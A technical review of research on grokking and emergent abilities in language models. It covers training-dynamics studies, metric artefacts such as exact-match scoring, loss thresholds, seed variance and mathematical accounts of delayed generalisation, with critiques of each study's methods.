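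The experiments with artificial tasks are stronger evidence because they changed what the attention heads attended to during training. In one task, a small transformer received 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 new ones. Each new digit depended on whether the number of ones among eight particular input digits was odd or even. The network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers nudged its attention towards the right digits. Learning which digits to attend to was clearly the main obstacle in this task, though natural text has no single right attention pattern that researchers could supply.

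Each Pythia task consisted of a single test item. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design because the models began to answer different items from the same task correctly at different points in training. The items still seem to rely on many of the same parts of the model. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most important attention heads for different copying items overlapped almost five times as much as expected by chance, although the figure varied a lot between seeds.

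Average accuracy over many such items would rise more gradually than accuracy on any one of them. If 100 items each flip from wrong to right at a different moment, spread evenly over 100,000 steps, the average rises by one percentage point every 1,000 steps. This may help explain an apparently conflicting result in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022). That paper examined tasks on which scores jump between smaller and larger models. During training, the models learned these tasks gradually, and their scores varied a lot from checkpoint to checkpoint.

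Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden. A gap of 1,000 steps in Pythia's training covers about 2 billion tokens, so a change spread over that much text could appear as a jump between two checkpoints. The gap is most of the length of the 2.5-billion-token period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

### Grammar with and without a familiar phrase

Sudden improvements during pretraining can differ from grokking. Grokking comes long after the training loss has settled, but the training loss dropped when induction heads formed. To look for something like grokking's delay in pretraining, researchers need to separate test items that resemble the model's training text from items that do not.

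Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, the researchers identified the shortest phrase that contains the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They called the pair exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and unexposed otherwise.

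They trained models with 60 million parameters for 2,000 steps, using three seeds and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then measured how much later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy than the exposed ones. To check whether any division of the pairs would produce such a lag, they randomly reassigned pairs to the two groups 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. They counted a lag as significant if fewer than 5% of the random divisions gave one at least as long.

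| Type of grammar item | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in steps, by run | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
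| Sentences with "there is" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six sets had a significant lag in at least two runs. Muckatira and colleagues selected these six from the 67 sets in BLiMP. They excluded 46 because the model learned them too early or never scored well on them, and others because they had no suitable short phrase, too few exposed pairs, or unexposed pairs that never reached 80%. These rules don't make the result circular, because none of them requires a lag, but they do limit it to grammar that a small model learns at a convenient point in a short run. The researchers then left the sixth set out of their main analysis, so their statement that the lag occurs "across five grammatical phenomena" is true partly because they dropped the set that didn't show it.

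The random divisions show that the two groups really differ, but not that exposure to the phrase is the reason. Phrases that appear in the training text are likely to be made of more common words, and a model may learn to handle common words sooner in any phrase. The definition of exposure also adds doubt, because it counts a phrase as exposed if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had begun to get the pair right before training on it. Comparing exposed and unexposed phrases made of equally common words would be more convincing.

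The delay is also much shorter than in the best-known arithmetic experiment. For the four types of grammar where all three runs reached 80% with a measurable lag, the median times suggest that unexposed pairs took about 1.4 to 3 times as long as exposed ones. In the 2022 division run, the ratio was around 1,000. The language models' training loss also fell throughout, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so they were still far from fitting their training text. Muckatira and colleagues call their finding an analogue of grokking, which seems fair.

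Their models with 35 million and 130 million parameters also generally learned exposed pairs first. But the smaller model reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the larger one on most sets, the opposite of what Baherwani and colleagues found with Pythia. The researchers suggest that a small model has less room to store examples and so has to find general patterns earlier. A simpler explanation is that they trained the larger model with half the learning rate.

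### Claims of grokking in larger models

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, common-sense questions and organic chemistry. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They report that the model memorises different groups of training passages at different times and improves on related test questions later, which they call local grokking.

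Li and colleagues count a passage as memorised once its loss has fallen below a low threshold and stays close to its final value. But OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once, so a passage can meet this condition before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier studies might have called it generalisation. It is generalisation by the usual definition, since the model is predicting text it has not yet trained on. The reported delay may therefore be a gap between predicting mathematical text well and answering mathematical questions well, and it would be surprising if the two abilities appeared at the same time.

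The way the researchers grouped the test questions causes a further problem. They sorted questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly every time, then matched these groups with groups of similar training passages. The accuracy of a group chosen this way must jump at that checkpoint, whether or not the model changed suddenly. The results for whole subjects, which avoid this problem, show that test scores began to rise steadily after the model had come to predict many of the training passages well. The delay was longer for mathematics and code than for the other two subjects.

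Muckatira and colleagues raise two more objections. Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining. They also had no held-out examples of the same kind as the training passages. Their results held when they varied the fine-tuning settings and the threshold for memorisation, but this does not address either objection.

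The researchers also found that, as test scores rose, related passages increasingly passed through the same experts. Test accuracy correlated with the difference between these routes at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four subjects, much more strongly than with training loss. With at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, so this is only weak evidence that routing tracks generalisation.

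In an earlier paper, *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) argued that the ability to copy from preceding text develops as a special form of grokking. They acknowledge that they tested only simple copying and could not train models large enough to study in-context learning more broadly. Baherwani and colleagues use "grokking" only for improvements that come after training loss has converged. The induction-head transition does not meet that definition, because training loss dropped at the same time. So far, there is better evidence that related abilities emerge with delays between them in pretraining than that models grok in the original sense.

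### Finding changes that the average loss hides

Most of these results depend on a score for one ability, such as completing a repeated sequence or choosing the grammatical sentence. These scores are easy to interpret and, unlike the progress measures for modular addition, can be used on different models. However, they reveal jumps only in abilities that someone thought to test.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, record the loss on each example at every checkpoint and group examples whose losses change at the same times. The examples in a group may depend on the same newly learned skill, and researchers can read them to work out what it is. Grouping the examples this way can reveal sharp changes that disappear when the losses are averaged.

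One example may need several skills, however, and its loss then mixes their effects. The method, called POLCA, therefore also divides each change in loss among different directions in which the parameters can move. The contribution of one direction is approximately

(slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance the parameters moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the parameters move 0.1 in a direction where an example's loss has a slope of −2, and 0.2 in another where the slope is +0.5. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1. The example's total loss falls by only 0.1, which hides half of the improvement from the first movement. Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the overall loss curves most strongly, and group examples separately for each direction.

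Researchers tested this method on a model trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by ordinary loss separated the digits by position, such as units and tens. Grouping by direction also picked out the cases that require carrying a digit, which the ordinary losses had not revealed. The method dates a breakthrough from the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so researchers still have to check the shape of the curve and the examples in the group.

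The local learning coefficient measures how freely a model's parameters can change without making its loss worse, and it doesn't require a named ability or groups of examples. For a checkpoint at a low point of the loss, it is defined by the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the allowed range has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10.

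If a model replaces one way of doing a task with another, λ may change even when the loss hardly does. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked estimates of λ, test loss, internal structure and behaviour as transformers were trained in two settings. It describes the results as preliminary evidence that changes in λ are linked to stages of development. Researchers can use a shift in λ to find a checkpoint worth examining, but they need other tests to find out which ability changed. Because λ is a single number for the whole model, it could also fail to reveal a small change in one ability, as the average loss does.

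## Comparing models of different sizes

Checkpoints show when a single model acquires an ability during training, but most of the debate about sudden abilities is about emergence, where finished models stay near chance up to some size and larger ones do much better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave emergent abilities their usual definition and added that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

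### Abilities that appeared with size

Wei and colleagues gathered their examples from published tests of models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which newer models have since overtaken. In many tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new case, and the model had to answer without further training. Several tests came from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks. The table gives the model size at which scores rose clearly above chance, and the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

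| Test | Model family | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers (BIG-bench) | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic test | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

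The last row shows a case where developers underestimated the effect of size. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when the prompt contained one example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance without that change, by being larger.

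The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models, as the two arithmetic rows show. In one model family, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at around 100 billion, but other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

Some of the abilities that appear in larger models may be skill at using the examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes tests of four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one of which relied on memory and the other on grammar.

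### How exact-match scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the way researchers had scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right:

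| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.9 on a ten-token answer cuts the expected number of errors from five to one, but the model still gets the whole answer wrong about two times in three. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the share of fully correct answers by 55 percentage points. A model could therefore improve steadily on every token and still score poorly on whole answers until its per-token accuracy was nearly perfect.

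To connect this with size, Schaeffer and colleagues used scaling laws, the finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token of the answer, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. Then, for an answer of L tokens:

chance of getting one token right: p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

chance of getting the whole answer right: p^L

average number of wrong tokens: L × (1 − p)

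For a long answer, p^L stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes in which p is already rising.

A result that Berti and colleagues call striking fits this account well. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of the sums right. If every answer had three digits, each with the same independent chance of being right, the accuracy per digit would be 22%, 43% and 93%. Because the model sizes are unevenly spaced, I compare gains per tenfold increase in parameters. The gain in whole-answer accuracy rises from 21 percentage points between the first two models to 64 between the last two, while the gain in per-digit accuracy falls from 64 points to 44. This comparison covers only three models, and real errors are not independent, since one missed carry can spoil several digits. Still, these figures give no reason to think that the underlying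 ability improved faster at the largest size.

### Which jumps vanished

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. Under exact-match scoring, performance jumped with model size when the correct answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

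They also generated more test problems, because a model with very low accuracy will often score zero on a short test. A model that solves 0.1% of problems, for example, has a 90% chance of solving none in a test of 100. On the longer tests, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, however narrowly. For LaMDA, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced this score with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. LaMDA's jumps also disappeared, though by Berti and colleagues' count this result covers only three tasks.

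More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified by hand in BIG-bench appeared under two of its 39 main metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score. This share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. Chance may have produced some of the rest, since 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations in which a jump could appear.

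Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately by changing the metric. The accuracy of small image classifiers at recognising handwritten digits rose gradually as the classifiers grew. When they had to classify several images in a row correctly to score a point, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced every published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

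Berti and colleagues reply that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and the model gives 2724, the edit distance is only one, but the answer is 7,000 too low. The size of the error matters to anyone who wants to use the model, but it is less relevant to whether the model's accuracy on each digit improved abruptly.

Their point about the longer tests is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted those results on a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes the final rise look small. For longer answers, accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% by the largest model. Using more test problems therefore showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but only changing the metric removed the steep rise.

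Berti and colleagues also list tasks where performance jumped under metrics that give partial credit, such as French-to-English translation scored with BLEU. However, BLEU rewards runs of several matching words, so it is partly all-or-nothing, like exact match. Wei and colleagues had found that loss improved with model size on six BIG-bench tasks while scores such as exact match and BLEU stayed flat. They doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

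### Abilities that wait for a loss threshold

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on each of 12 tests, whatever their size.

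On eight tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 11% for the actual next token. The 28 smaller models never got clearly above chance on these four tests.

A loss threshold would explain why the size at which an ability appears can vary so much. For a fixed amount of training text, loss is roughly

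L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where α is now positive and L∞ is the floor that loss approaches as models grow. If an ability needs a loss of η, it needs N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Take η = 2.2, L∞ = 1.8, N₀ = 1 billion and α = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration. The ability then needs about 21 billion parameters. If more training text lowers the floor to 1.7, it needs only about 10 billion. This fits one of Du and colleagues' examples, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text.

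The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used continuous metrics on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability that models gave the right option stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve earlier, but they point out that it can improve without any learning about the questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that ignores the question and gives each letter 25% scores 0.75, while one that always gives 70% to A and 10% to each of the others averages 1.02. A gradual shift from the second set of probabilities to the first would look like smooth progress. In their runs, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves could have the same explanation.

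This is the best evidence that scoring does not explain every case, but it supports a delayed start rather than a leap, because scores climbed gradually above the threshold. Du and colleagues checked continuous metrics only on the two exams, so the mathematics results still depend on exact match.

It is also unclear whether the models learned the subject matter at that point or only how multiple-choice questions work. However, scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are simply harder. The figure of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which, after a change in the kind of text, two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on later tasks.

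Sharp thresholds can also appear in loss, which is a continuous metric. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers mixed a small set of invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred with model size, and both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text. They are not inductive leaps, because the ability involved is memorisation.

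### Easy and hard questions that cancel

A flat average need not mean that nothing is changing. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell back and rose again, while scores on hard questions fell and then rose. Invented numbers for two equal groups show how these trends could cancel:

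| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40% | 46% | 42% | 55% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% | 41% |

The average suggests that nothing happens until size 4, when both groups are finally improving together.

A hard question about which way heat "doesn't flow" under the second law of thermodynamics shows why performance might fall before it rises as models get larger. Smaller models assigned an average probability of only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that handles most of the sentence correctly but misses the negation does worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that mid-sized models overfit, but they offer less direct evidence.

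Their sorting method may exaggerate the pattern. They ranked questions by the scores of all the models below the threshold, then plotted the scores of those same models. Suppose the smallest models give every option about the same probability, and slightly larger ones become more confident without becoming more accurate. The questions they happen to get right will end up in the easy group and the ones they get wrong in the hard group, so the two groups' scores will diverge even if no model has learned anything. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would remove this problem.

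Wu and Lo also used a continuous metric based on the probability of the right option. It smoothed out the jump on a set of questions in Persian, but scores on MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test still rose sharply past the threshold. The metric's effect therefore depends on the task, even for the same models. Wu and Lo then used the separate trends to forecast the rise, and they caution that some emergent tasks may not follow this pattern.

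### Runs that either succeed or fail

A weakness of all these comparisons is that they usually include only one training run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measured how much this matters by training small transformers with 200 seeds at each size. The transformers trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position, and wrote the answer backwards. The test used 40-digit numbers.

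At many sizes, the runs formed a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. The share of runs that succeeded, by getting more than 20% of the sums right, rose much more gradually, as did the average score of the successful runs.

An idealised case shows how a smooth average and sudden leaps can both be real. Suppose that every run scores either 0 or 100, and that the chance of success rises steadily over six sizes:

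| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Average of many runs | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Most common score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One set of single runs | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Another set of single runs | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The average climbs steadily, although no run scores 40 or 60. A researcher who trained one model of each size would see a single clean leap about 55% of the time, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In nearly all other cases, the score would drop at least once as the models grew. Averaging over separate skills also smooths the curve, which is how some theories explain the steady fall in overall loss.

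The runs still formed two groups when the researchers scored each sum by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create the grouping. Baherwani and colleagues' work on Pythia checkpoints suggests that the odds improve with size because larger models learn the necessary attention patterns more reliably.

The addition experiment did show one abrupt change. Networks with a single layer added numbers of the practised lengths perfectly but never generalised to longer ones, however wide the networks were. When the researchers increased the depth, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. This ability does seem to require a minimum size, but that minimum is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, and an experiment with a single run per size could easily miss it.

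Larger models are not always more likely to succeed. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs became more accurate. Some U-shaped curves in the literature could therefore reflect chance differences between runs rather than larger models choosing plausible wrong answers, as Wu and Lo propose.

Whether full-sized language models divide in the same way is less certain. Pretraining one 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU-style questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or higher. All the runs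 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. The loss on the questions was also split, and a statistical test confirmed that this split was very unlikely to be due to chance.

But random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. The groups differed mostly in whether a model had learned to give a valid option at all, which is much easier than answering exam questions correctly. The runs also shared nearly all their starting weights, so this experiment is weak evidence of how much 80 independent pretraining runs would differ.

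The same averaging affects surveys of many models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. This is good evidence that scores across the whole field rise without a common jump. It cannot rule out jumps within a family of models, because different families would jump at different sizes.

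### What a claim of sudden emergence must survive

A claim that an ability emerges suddenly as models get larger must also hold on a continuous metric. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right option is a safer metric than the Brier score, which can improve when a model's guesses become better calibrated. For long answers, the loss on each token of the correct answer reveals steady improvement that can be hidden by scoring that requires the whole answer to be right.

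Even with the right metric, a test needs enough problems to detect rare successes. If a small model solves one problem in 1,000 on average, the test needs about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. With fewer problems, scores may stay at zero across several model sizes only because the test is too short.

Each model size also needs several seeds, and more than researchers usually train when success is rare. If one run in five succeeds at some size, it takes 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Reporting every run, not just the average, shows whether the scores form two groups.

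The sizes must also be close together. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the last was 26 times as large as the one before it. Any rise within that gap would look sudden. Four more models, each about twice as large as the one before, would fill the gap, but training each with 14 seeds would take 56 runs, including 14 for a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Du and colleagues used checkpoints to get closely spaced measurements with much less compute, but they trained each of their three larger models only once, so those checkpoints cannot be used to estimate how often another run would behave differently.

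## Mathematical accounts of the delay and the jump

Repeated runs and closely spaced model sizes can show that an ability appeared suddenly, but not why. Several mathematical accounts offer possible explanations. Two address the delay between memorising and generalising in modular arithmetic, and the others address why learning comes in jumps at all.

### The cost of storing examples

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training with weight decay lowers:

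total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which the second term penalises. Training therefore strengthens whichever part of the network produces high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call such a part efficient.

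A network can fit the training pairs in a modular addition table by memorising the answers or by learning a general rule. Memorising each extra pair takes larger weights, but the rule needs no increase because it already covers the new pair. Suppose that memorising takes one unit of weight size per pair and the rule takes 1,000 units in total. With 500 pairs, memorising takes half as many units as the rule, and with 4,000 it takes four times as many. The two are equal at 1,000 pairs, the critical dataset size.

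Grokking follows if the network also learns the rule more slowly than the list. The network memorises first, and the rule then gradually replaces the list because the rule gives the same scores with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made tables of answers, one for the rule and one for the list, where training adjusted only how strongly each table counted. The delay appeared when the rule's table needed smaller weights for the same scores but was slower to learn. When it needed larger weights, held-out loss never fell, and when the two tables were learned equally fast, held-out loss fell along with training loss.

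They then measured the weights needed to produce a given score in one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random answers to isolate memorising, and used large training sets to isolate the rule, keeping only the networks whose scores came almost entirely from the circle algorithm. The weights needed grew with the size of the dataset for random answers and stayed flat for the rule, although both varied a lot between seeds.

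### Networks that lose the rule

If training favours the solution with the smaller weight decay penalty, generalisation should be reversible. When a network that has learned the rule is trained further on fewer pairs than the critical size, memorising has the smaller penalty, so the rule should fade even though none of the remaining pairs contradicts it. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. The strength of weight decay, α, should not affect the dataset size at which it happens, because doubling α doubles the penalty on both solutions.

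The experiments matched both predictions. The networks were trained on all 12,769 pairs, then on only a subset. Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high when the subset was large and fell to nearly zero when it was small, with a sharp transition in between. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and rearrangement tables, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

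The networks may have forgotten some of what they learned from the removed pairs, but forgetting alone gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold in the size of the subset, or the same threshold at every strength of weight decay. Both effects were predicted before the experiment, which makes them better evidence than an explanation fitted to grokking curves afterwards.

The theory allows but does not require the list and the rule to coexist near the critical size, giving middling accuracy. In 200 runs from random starting weights, with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clear partial generalisation after a delay, including one that reached 83% accuracy. Other runs stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

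In these runs, a network trained from scratch reached about 70% held-out accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that started with the rule ended at 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on how efficient the two solutions are, the starting point would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights affect which versions of the list and the rule a network finds.

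The most serious gap in Varma and colleagues' theory concerns networks that generalise without weight decay, as Doshi and colleagues' did. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour small weights, which would have the same effect as weight decay but more slowly. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it. The theory also assumes, without explaining why, that networks learn the rule slowly.

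### A race between two measured speeds

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, directly measured how fast models generalise and how fast they memorise. They trained two-layer transformers on half of a table for division modulo a prime p and recorded how many epochs each took to reach 99% held-out accuracy. They also recorded how long the same models took to reach 99% training accuracy on an equal number of random examples, which they could only memorise. The delay should begin at the model size where memorising becomes faster than generalising.

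Memorising time depended on how much of a model's storage capacity the examples would fill. Specifying a random answer among V tokens takes log₂V bits, and Song and Ye estimated that their models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For n examples and a model with P parameters:

f = n log₂V / (0.785 P)

memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

With p = 113, half the table has 6,328 pairs and there are 115 tokens, so the answers amount to about 43,300 bits. A model with 200,000 parameters has f = 0.28 and should take about 259 epochs to memorise them, while a model twice as large has f = 0.14 and should take about 56 epochs.

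Over the range of model sizes where the delay began, the time needed to generalise fell less steeply with size than the time needed to memorise. Some small models that could store the whole training set therefore generalised without memorising it first, so having enough capacity to memorise is evidently not sufficient to produce a delay.

Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which the two curves crossed and the model size at which the delay began had a rank correlation of 0.988. The delay typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossing point, so the crossing point predicts the trend across primes better than it predicts the exact model size. This gap also changed with the training settings, so researchers have to recalibrate the prediction for each set-up.

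### A prime beyond which the delay should disappear

Song and Ye also made a prediction for larger tables. They fitted formulas for both times to the ten primes, using a narrower range of f for memorising:

memorising time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5 f)

generalising time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

For p = 113, these formulas give the following times in epochs:

| Parameters | Memorising | Generalising |
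|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 |
| 250,000 | 90 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |
| 10,000,000 | 3 | 2 |

The curves cross twice, and memorising is faster only between the crossings. A larger prime p gives the model more to memorise, which brings the crossings closer together. The fitted curves touch at a single point when p is about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger primes, no model size should show a delay in every run.

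At the primes 193, 197 and 199, none of the model sizes tested had a delay with all ten seeds. Five combinations of prime and model size at 173, 181 and 191 did. Consistent delays therefore did disappear, but at a larger prime than the central estimate.

This result depends heavily on the requirement that every seed show a delay. At the prime 199, 30 of the 190 runs still showed a delay, including seven of the ten runs at one model size. Training more seeds makes the requirement harder for any size to meet. A delay of even one epoch counted, and many of the shortest delays that Song and Ye list for smaller primes were under six epochs, so they have little in common with the long delay in the 2022 division run.

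Song and Ye trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, and left it on when measuring training accuracy but not held-out accuracy. When they measured memorisation of random examples with dropout off, it was two to fourteen times faster. Some networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised the training pairs first. A fairer comparison may still show the same trend across primes, but the exact crossing points would probably change.

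### Why learning starts slowly and then speeds up

Networks may learn slowly at first partly because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) worked out the consequences for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Two of these layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but they learn differently.

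The associations between inputs and outputs in the training data split into independent patterns, each with a strength s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants is a stronger pattern than the distinctions between the two animals or the two plants because it accounts for more of the data.

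Take one pattern, and suppose its signal passes through a weight a in the first layer and a weight b in the second. The network then represents the pattern with strength u = ab, and its error is (s − ab)²/2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The constant τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight's rate of change is multiplied by the other weight, so when both are near zero, both barely move. By the product rule, u changes at the rate (a² + b²)(s − u)/τ. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and this becomes

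τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. Solving the equation from a starting value u₀ gives an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The network reaches half of the pattern's full strength at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1). Weaker patterns wait longer because s is in the denominator. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the times are:

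| Strength of the pattern | Two layers: 10% learned | Two layers: 90% learned | One layer: 10% learned | One layer: 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

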